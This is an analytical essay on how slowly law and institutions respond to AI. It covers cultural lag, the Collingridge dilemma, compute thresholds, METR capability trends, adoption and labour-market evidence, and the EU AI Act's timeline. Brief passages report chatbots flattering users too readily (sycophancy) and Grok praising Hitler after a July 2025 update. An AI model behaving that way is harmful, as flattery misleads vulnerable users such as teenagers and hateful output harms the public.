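# AI-driven change and the speed of legislative and institutional response

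## What it means for institutions to respond too slowly

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, is a recent example. The European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed the Act in April 2021. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, appeared nineteen months later, in November 2022, while EU governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating the text. The Commission had written its proposal for AI systems with a specific purpose, which ChatGPT lacks. Tekla Emborg pointed out in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the proposal did not even define general-purpose AI. The omission was still causing disputes in the final weeks of the talks, in late 2023, when negotiators disagreed over whether the Act should cover the most capable models.

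### Cultural lag, the dilemma of control and the pacing problem

Social scientists have described delays of this kind for about a century. William Ogburn, an American sociologist, gave the idea its first systematic form in 1922 and named it cultural lag. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* sets out the reasoning. Inventions tend to accumulate exponentially, because each new element of a culture can combine with existing ones. The parts of a culture depend on one another, so a change in one part forces adjustments elsewhere. In modern societies, the first change is usually technological, and institutions and social structure adjust afterward. The lag is the period of disequilibrium between the two. Ogburn's main test case was compensation for workplace accidents. Factories had filled with dangerous machines well before American states made employers pay for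 the injuries.

Ogburn's theory is weakest on measurement. To say that a law came twenty years late, one has to know when it should have come, which depends on what one thinks the law should be. Critics attacked Ogburn for this subjectivity. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the theory's reception, the theory survived because it let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing to measure something. Anyone who estimates how far the law has fallen behind faces the same problem.

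David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, offered a reason why the delay might be hard to avoid. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in a passage Adam Thierer quotes in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). Once the need is clear, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. This is the Collingridge dilemma, or dilemma of control.

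*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why a new technology's harms are hard to correct once they become visible. A young technology is still changing, and its effects become visible only after firms have built it into products and sold them at scale, and people have arranged their habits around them. That same process creates companies, workers and customers who want the technology to continue as it is and therefore oppose correcting its harms.

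Thierer treats the dilemma as little more than a restatement of the pacing problem. That seems to merge two different difficulties. A parliament that could pass a law in a month would have solved the pacing problem in its plain form, but it would still be guessing about a technology whose effects nobody had seen. Learning more about those effects doesn't necessarily settle the matter either. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch the stock can bear. Political pressure pushes officials toward optimistic assumptions, and the fleet takes too much despite laws meant to restrain it.

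Collingridge also listed several ways to keep control possible, among them keeping a range of technical options open and choosing technologies whose errors people can correct later. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that scholars cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

The phrase "pacing problem" is the subtitle of the 2011 book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert. In it, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued that the gap has two sources on the legal side. Lawmakers write statutes as if circumstances will not change, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades. He illustrated the first source with American air-pollution law. In 1990 Congress tied the states' duties to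 the ozone standard then in force, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard periodically. When the agency changed the standard in 1997, the duties no longer made sense.

Marchant relied on exponential trends, such as the number of transistors on a chip and the growth of genetic knowledge, to measure the speed of technology. These trends are a good guide to what engineers and biologists can do, but they don't reliably show how other people are affected. There is also no obvious way to compare a doubling time for transistors with the years a bill spends in committee.

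In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland argues that law should not ignore a technology until it nears the market, though he presents the case for waiting fairly. Under that approach, law would deal early on only with familiar matters such as contracts, patents and the consent of research subjects. He rejects it partly because lawyers who follow a technology from the start will understand it better, and partly because technologies become "locked in" as they connect to other systems, until significant change is difficult or impossible. His argument is strongest where a design soon becomes difficult to change, and it gives less reason to hurry over a product that its maker can alter with a software update.

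### Governance cycles and general-purpose AI

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the capabilities of the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The facts can change while a policy is still being prepared. They add that some institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research.

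One example is the compute threshold. Compute is the computing power used to train a model, and regulators measure it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule was practical because developers know the figure before release, and for years more training compute had gone along with more capability.

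Developers then found another way to make models more capable. In inference-time scaling, a trained model uses more computing power each time it runs (inference), generating intermediate steps before its final output. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at this stage, gives the example of a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in a single pass but might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. The second model would fall well under the training-compute threshold. The paper also compares existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference.

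It is less certain how far this undermines the thresholds. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) calls the development a big challenge to the approach, but notes that, as of March 2025, many techniques hit plateaus, so someone who ran a model of GPT-4's level with 100,000 times the inference compute might waste most of it. Adding inference to the threshold is also awkward, because the threshold is supposed to separate models that could be dangerous from models that could not, while the amount of inference depends on what a user is willing to spend. Bengio and colleagues say only that the new technique "may challenge" thresholds. They have shown that a measure is going out of date, but not that anyone has been harmed as a result.

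The thresholds also illustrate the risk of moving early. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that prescriptive rules for a new technology can lock early assumptions into law. The assumption that danger increases with training compute may be one of them. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act on thin evidence, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, with more emphasis on what officials can know.

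### Slow-onset and sudden harm

The damage a delay does depends on how the harm arrives. A sudden harm begins with an event that people can date, even when most of its effects come later. The reactor fire and meltdown at Chernobyl in 1986 killed roughly thirty-five people within a short time, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, and experts project about 4,000 later cancer deaths, spread over decades, among some five million people who received lower doses.

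A slow-onset harm builds up through many small changes, with no single event that marks its start. Air pollution from cars is the standard example, since each additional car made a city's air only slightly worse. The article describes the usual order of events: "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", and the cleanup came afterwards.

Slow-onset harm is harder to respond to for reasons besides the lack of a clear date. An innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable buyers and sellers, while its harms are often delayed and spread thinly across the public. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. They also describe a possible slow-onset harm from AI, the gradual loss of people's ability to think and decide for themselves. Researchers who see a change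 in how people make decisions may not be able to tell whether it is a brief adjustment to a new tool or a lasting shift. This question may matter most, and take longest to answer, for children, whose habits and skills are still forming.

### The five stages of response time

Response time is the time from the first credible sign of a harm to a remedy that works in practice. It has five stages, so it is longer than the time a legislature spends on a bill.

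| Stage | What happens | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Researchers, victims or officials collect signs of a harm and argue over its cause | A public body with the power to respond accepts that the harm is real and has a plausible cause |
| Agenda-setting | The problem competes with others for attention | Someone with authority puts forward a formal proposal, such as a bill or draft rule |
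| Enactment | Lawmakers or regulators negotiate the text | They adopt a binding measure |
| Implementation | Agencies write detailed rules and hire staff; firms prepare | The duties apply, and an agency is able to check them |
| Enforcement | Agencies and courts deal with those who do not comply | Conduct changes enough for the harm to fall |

The Commission's April 2021 proposal ended agenda-setting for the AI Act, and ChatGPT was released during enactment. For general-purpose models, negotiators had to return to part of the recognition stage while the bill was before them. Stages can overlap or repeat, and a government can skip some. If an existing statute already forbids the conduct, an agency or court may go almost straight from recognition to enforcement.

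The last two stages are the easiest to forget. A law with no inspectors to enforce it does little for the people it is supposed to protect, even if newspapers report it as a response. Conversely, a company may change a harmful product as soon as a bill looks likely to pass, which shortens the response time even though the legislature moves no faster.

### Three claims that people often run together

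Arguments about AI and slow institutions tend to shift between three claims: that law lags behind technology, that the lag causes serious harm, and, most ambitiously, that AI will make harm unfold too quickly for any correction to come in time.

Let *R* be the response time, and let *H* be the time from the first credible sign of a harm until lock-in, the state in which a change has become very difficult or impossible to reverse. A correction arrives in time if *R* is smaller than *H*. People who say that law lags behind technology are comparing the rate at which new systems appear with the rate at which new law appears. That comparison doesn't measure *R* or *H*, and the gap between the two rates can be enormous even when *H* is comfortably longer than *R*.

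The lag causes lasting harm of this kind only if *R* exceeds *H* in some case where the damage is large and an earlier measure would have prevented much of it. Damage before lock-in also counts, because people who fall ill while waiting for clean air do not get those years back when the law arrives. Each of these points has to be established from evidence about a particular harm, and the record is mixed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often lagged and then caught up. Campaigners commonly lost at first, but as the number of cars or factories grew, they could more easily show that the problem was big enough to regulate, and engineers meanwhile made the remedies cheaper. The article counts this pattern as success only where the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible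 change.

Many new technologies were easier to regulate because they did harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory still emits substances whose chemistry scientists understand, and a regulator can limit the emissions without understanding the machinery. Control has been harder where the risk depends on how people and governments react to an innovation, or where the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability. General-purpose AI resembles these harder cases more than it resembles car exhaust, so the record of pollution control is only partly reassuring.

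The EU's AI Act shows that delay and harm are only loosely connected. If the EU had adopted the text by the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, the law would have had no rules written for general-purpose models. Because the talks dragged on, negotiators could still add such rules, and the Act that entered into force in 2024 contains them. Even someone who regrets that the rules came late can doubt that adopting the earlier text would have been better.

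The claim that AI is shrinking the time available to respond needs further evidence, because it forecasts both that *H*, the time a harm takes to become irreversible, will fall and that *R*, the time institutions take to respond, will not fall enough to match it. As a hypothetical example, if a harm took thirty years to become irreversible and the response took fifteen, institutions would have time to spare. If AI cut the thirty years to ten, the same response would come five years too late. The monthly improvement of AI models does not establish that *H* would fall this far. It shows how fast laboratories can build better systems, while *H* depends on how quickly people and firms use those systems and how long the consequences take to become irreversible. *R* also need not stay at fifteen years.

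## How fast AI spreads and changes work

Several steps separate a better model from a changed job, and they happen at very different speeds. Researchers invent a method or train a better model, a company builds a product with it, people start using the product, and eventually organizations, laws and habits adjust. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes these steps and argues that AI will transform the economy over decades. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan listed a measure and some typical obstacles for each step.

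| Step | Example | Usual measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A large language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
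| Adaptation | Products tailored closely to each person | Economic indicators | Firms have to reorganize; laws and norms have to change |

Early adoption and adaptation make up diffusion. Much of the dispute over AI's speed comes from people treating a figure for one step as proof of how fast the next is happening.

### Capability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps. METR estimates the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time and calls this the 50 percent time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the agent usually finishes much sooner.

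METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months for models released since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. A revised version of the measure in January 2026, with more long tasks, gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have since put the doubling time at roughly four months, a rate at which the horizon grows eightfold in a year.

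The pace may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the January revision, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and can't keep doing so once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets. METR's data can't currently settle the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, and by May 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its current tasks give unreliable values above 16 hours.

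The tasks are also more clearly defined than most work. They come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with self-contained instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, because they know nothing of the project beforehand. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when they are scored on the whole result instead of only on automatic tests. On software tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. To hand work over to an agent, a manager would need to know in advance which of these groups a task belongs to.

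Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to the early data for several measures of AI capability and checked how well they predicted the later data. The index, METR's horizon and a set of mathematics tests all showed a speed-up. Reasoning models, which use inference-time scaling, brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Since then the index has risen fairly steadily, by about 14 points a year according to Epoch's September 2026 figures.

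A fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Epoch's researchers note that the other three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, which makes it easier for companies to train models. There is therefore good evidence that AI is improving faster than before at some tasks, but much weaker evidence of this for tasks such as negotiating a contract or managing a hospital ward.

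### Adoption by consumers, firms and workers

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Anyone with a browser could start using it immediately, and most people paid nothing, so this growth did not require companies to reorganize.

Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers mislead. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they criticize a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, much faster than Facebook, Spotify and Netflix. They object that social networks are of little use until one's friends join, that Spotify began by invitation only, and that Netflix required a subscription. They also point out that ChatGPT apparently needed another year to get from 100 to 200 million, but its growth since then has weakened that argument. Their evidence about how people use the product is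 stronger. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day.

Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than consumers. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 percent of American firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share had risen from 18 to 22 percent over eight months.

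Older figures from the same survey are not comparable because, until November 2025, the Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that adoption under the old question grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, to a little under 10 percent. By December, under the new question, it stood at about 18 percent. Manufacturers' reported use rose by 159 percent between the two series. Much of the apparent jump from one series to the other is due to the change in wording.

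The survey also gives every firm equal weight, whether it is a corner shop or a bank. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, while those with 250 or more make up less than 1 percent of firms but employ over half the workforce. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18 percent of firms use AI, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. At least half of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI. In an Atlanta Fed survey of executives, firms that have adopted AI employ 78 percent of the workforce, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption by organizations at 88 percent.

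The low and high adoption figures can all be right, because a firm counts as an adopter whether it has rebuilt a department around AI or has one person using it to draft advertisements. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions.

Surveys of individuals show the same shallow use. About 41 percent of American workers used generative AI on the job in November 2025, but only 12 percent had used it daily in the previous week, according to a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming that Allen cites. Both shares had grown by nearly a third in a year, so about three in ten users were still daily users. There is no sign in these figures that the typical user had come to depend on generative AI more. In the Atlanta Fed survey, 35 percent of executives used AI for up to an hour a week and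 29 percent for one to five hours. An earlier study by Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that generative AI assisted with 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all American work hours in 2024.

If the share of workers using AI kept growing by 31 percent a year, it would double in about two and a half years. METR's horizon would double seven times in that period. The comparison is loose, because the share of workers cannot pass 100 percent while task length has no such limit, but it gives some idea of how much faster AI capabilities are growing than AI use at work.

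### Output and employment

Programming should show the effects of AI early, since the models are good at it and programmers adopted them quickly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

The likely explanation is that writing code was never the only thing holding software back. People still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and find people who want it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that earlier technologies have already sped up the parts of a job that were easy to speed up, so AI often helps with steps that were not the bottleneck. They add that people in law and scientific research may use the extra productivity mainly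 to compete harder with one another. For example, litigants would not get justice any sooner if they all filed twice as many documents.

Evidence on jobs is more contested. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, used records from ADP, a large payroll company. It ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment by age group. From late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The paper's August 2026 update put the gap for young workers at 19 percent but found no widespread displacement.

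Several researchers have studied wider groups of workers and found little effect from AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects of more than 2 percent on earnings or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread, and that the shift had begun before ChatGPT. The journalist Derek Thompson pointed to ordinary economic growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable (discussed in Kapoor and Narayanan, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026).

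These findings contradict the Stanford study less than they appear to. Workers in their early twenties in a few occupations are a small part of the labor force, so changes in their employment can easily have little effect on a national average. It is harder to be sure that AI caused the decline, which began around the time that interest rates rose and technology companies reversed their pandemic hiring spree. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compare workers within the same firm, which controls for any shock that affects all of a firm's workers equally, but a firm short of money may well cut its junior programmers first with or without AI.

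If AI is the cause, it had a measurable effect on employment within three years of ChatGPT's release, when few firms used AI for much. This is possible because hiring can change before the work does. An employer who expects AI to handle junior tasks can stop recruiting juniors this year and reorganize later. The employer doesn't have to dismiss anyone, so the harm has no obvious starting date, and applicants may not know why they were turned down.

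### Comparison with earlier technologies

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) examined when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies over nearly two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag varied widely between countries and was shorter for newer technologies.

Adoption lag here means the time a technology takes to arrive in a country. By that standard, ChatGPT's lag was close to zero wherever OpenAI offered it, because people could use it on the day it was released. This is a break with the past, but it concerns arrival, the part of diffusion that the internet had already made easy.

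Bick, Blandin and Deming found that about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached 20 percent after three years. Stanford HAI likewise reports that generative AI reached nearly 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the computer or the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that comparing the spread of generative AI with that of the computer ignores hours of use, and that a computer was expensive while a chatbot is cheap or free. Someone who bought a computer in 1984 probably planned to use it. They conclude, in a passage quoted in *Lab vs. Life* on the blog Second Thoughts, that by some measures generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the computer did. That is possible, though nobody has shown it. Some of generative AI's early lead also comes from running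 on the computers, phones and networks that earlier generations spent decades installing.

One precedent for AI's effect on work is the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned the factory floor so that each machine had its own motor, which took decades. If AI resembles electricity in this respect, surveys that count its users measure adoption but not the reorganization of work that would bring the large gains.

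### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

The two authors expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, including predictions of crime, insurance claims and child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used modern language models. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

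Learning is also slower when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed every human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve through trial and correction, but they do so on public roads, and the process has taken more than two decades. A company can't speed this up much by hiring better programmers, and regulators would have reason to object if it tried to move faster.

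In the last step, the obstacles are almost entirely outside the technology. American air traffic control still runs on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved can see the problems this causes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They therefore say that people should not treat a disappointing new model as support for their view, or a breakthrough as evidence against it.

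They also call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction, which matters to anyone who cites it against new laws. Some of the limits they describe are rules, such as the Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If AI spreads slowly in hospitals partly because the law slows it, its slow spread doesn't show that the law is unnecessary.

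### Objections to a slow spread

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress, disputes nearly all of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract, hire specialists and train staff, while a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just types in the treatment plan. The paper cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

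Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey that gives a quite different picture of doctors' habits. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Most of the use they describe was more routine, such as transcribing dictated notes. "Clinical decisions" can cover a great deal, and the survey's figure is too far from the earlier one for either to be strong evidence alone. The AI Futures account of how AI enters a profession is better supported. Allen notes that early workplace surveys found a good deal of AI use without managers' knowledge or approval. He doubts that this still explains much of the gap between surveys, since executives now report high adoption too.

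AI can also reach people through software they already have. When xAI updated Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, in July 2025, the new version began praising Hitler. After a brief suspension, millions of people continued to consult it, though none of them had decided to adopt anything new. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new capabilities now reach users instantly, but think this has sped up diffusion only slightly, because people take as long as ever to change their habits.

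Their own example suggests that the effect can be larger. Hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models when users had to select them from a menu. With GPT-5, OpenAI let the software choose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. The learning curve that had held people back for almost a year was due at least partly to product design. Hospital procedures may be harder to change than a software menu.

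The most far-reaching objection is that a sufficiently flexible AI system might adapt to jobs as they stand, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to rearrange jobs around the machine. Second Thoughts raises this possibility on behalf of those who expect fast change. AI Futures similarly compares consulting AI to a lawyer consulting a paralegal, which requires no new kind of office. New companies without old procedures could also take business from slower ones, so AI could spread before the slower ones change.

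There is little evidence for this yet. OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their operations, which suggests that integration still takes skilled people and time. But the claim is about future systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI comes to improve itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critique, separates the idea that AI's effects will be gradual at first from the idea that AI is continuous with past technologies, which they tend to combine. The first could be true without the second, so a slow start doesn't rule out faster change later.

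In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan still expect AI to change the labor market slowly, but they don't apply the same argument to deliberate misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They argue that the outcome of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. They favor strengthening the defenses of hospitals, schools and power grids over restricting the models.

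### Which speed a legislature has to match

How soon attackers can use a new AI capability depends on how fast it is developed and released. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download or rent are at most a few months behind the best ones. A legislature that starts drafting a law when a dangerous capability first appears in a laboratory will therefore finish long after attackers have it. Measures meant to help in the meantime, such as security patches or an agency's emergency powers, have to be in place beforehand.

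Harms from consumer products grow with the number of users, over a year or two. AI companions are an example, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the harms of overly agreeable chatbots surprised most observers. Many millions of teenagers may have used such a product before researchers agree on how it affects them. Lawmakers have somewhat longer to respond than they do with an attack, and a software update can still correct the product later, but it can't undo any harm users have already suffered.

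For employment, the speed that matters is how fast firms reorganize, and so far they have done so slowly enough for an ordinary legislature to keep up. The Stanford findings still call for some caution, because hiring may change years before most firms have adapted, and a graduate who can't find a first job in 2026 gains little from a training program that opens in 2031. Much of the delay in responding comes from not knowing whether there is a problem, so governments could shorten it without passing laws faster, for example by collecting better data on entry-level hiring.

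AI has been slowest to change decisions by courts, hospitals and welfare offices, because errors there can do serious harm and existing rules require caution. A legislature can partly control how fast these institutions adopt AI by changing those rules. The main risk is that it loosens them to speed up adoption before anyone knows how to catch the errors the rules were preventing.

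## How long legislatures take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. Companies in the European Union that sell or use AI to screen job applicants will have to meet its requirements for high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, six years and seven months later. Passing the law took about half of that time, and the rest is for preparing to apply it. California and Illinois have put narrower AI laws into effect within a year of introducing them.

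### From a draft to a binding duty

Legislatures don't have time to address every problem, so a bill first needs a place on the agenda. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. Nearly half mention security weaknesses in AI systems. Only 36 mention rising inequality or worsening jobs, and seven of those describe measures in any detail. The collection leaves out general laws that also cover AI, and a language model classified the documents, so the counts are a rough measure of attention and a poor measure of how well the law protects people. Still, they suggest that slow-onset harms, such as rising inequality, are at a disadvantage in getting onto the agenda.

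A committee then has to take charge of the bill, hear witnesses and correct the draft. Disputes over which committee is responsible can delay the bill by months. In the European Parliament, two committees ended up sharing the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Historic Timeline*, news of that arrangement came in December 2021, and the committees first discussed the bill together in January 2022, nine months after the proposal. In a similar dispute in Washington, some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

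Most bills also need two bodies to agree on one text. In the EU these are the elected Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national government ministers. In the United States they are the House and the Senate, and the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate. This deliberate duplication makes it harder for a narrow or temporary majority to rewrite the law and gives other people a chance to find mistakes.

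A veto lets one more person stop a bill. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, regardless of how people used them, and so might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. The veto delayed legislation by a year, and whether that hurt the public depends on which bill was better.

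Elections interrupt legislative work because members leave to campaign and majorities change. When a two-year U.S. Congress ends, every bill it hasn't passed dies and the sponsors have to start again. An approaching election can also speed up the work, as it did when EU negotiators tried to finish the AI Act before the European elections of June 2024. Most laws also have a phase-in period before the duties apply, which gives companies notice and officials time to write guidance and hire inspectors.

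The second vote, the veto and the notice period protect people from hasty or unfair laws, and elections give a legislature its authority. But nobody planned the months a bill spends waiting for committees to settle which of them has jurisdiction over it, or for a standards body that has missed its deadline. Legislatures could shorten waits like these without giving up a safeguard.

### The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2028

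Because the Parliament started slowly, the Council finished its position first, on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared. The Council wanted to impose some requirements on general-purpose AI through implementing acts, which are detailed rules the Commission adopts later, according to the Parliament research service's briefing *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (EPRS, 2023). National governments had therefore seen the gap on general-purpose AI before most of the public had heard of ChatGPT, but they left the duties to be set later.

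The Parliament went further. In April 2023, Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position* reported that newly released AI systems had prompted the members in charge of the bill to look at general-purpose AI. Some members wanted a separate law on it. By then, the committee vote had been postponed several times. The committees approved their text in May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, and the full Parliament followed on June 14. The late addition probably delayed the Parliament, but it is hard to say by how much because the Parliament was already behind the Council.

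Negotiators reached a deal on the EU AI Act on December 9, 2023, after three days of talks, but the law did not enter into force for almost eight more months. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline 13 March* (2024) projected entry into force by about June 2024. Lawyers and linguists still had to check the text, the Council had to approve it, and the EU did not publish it until July.

In EU law, entry into force often only starts a transition period. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a regulator can enforce a duty from its date of application, and the AI Act has several such dates. The table combines the dates in the Council of the EU's *Timeline* with those in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Its last column counts completed months.

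| Date | Event | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | |
| December 6, 2022 | The Council agrees its position | 1 year 7 months |
| June 14, 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position | 2 years 1 month |
| December 9, 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | 2 years 7 months |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| February 2, 2025 | The first bans apply, for example on social scoring | 3 years 9 months |
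| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 4 years 3 months |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties apply; the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties apply to stand-alone systems | 6 years 7 months |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in products such as medical devices and toys | 7 years 3 months |

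A legal duty can take effect before anyone has the power to enforce it. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models had duties for a year before the European Commission could fine them. According to Data Protection Report, the national authorities that police the Act's bans received their powers only in August 2026, eighteen months after the bans began to apply.

The original Act set earlier deadlines for high-risk systems, August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for those in products. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two main reasons for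 the delay. The technical standards on how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities.

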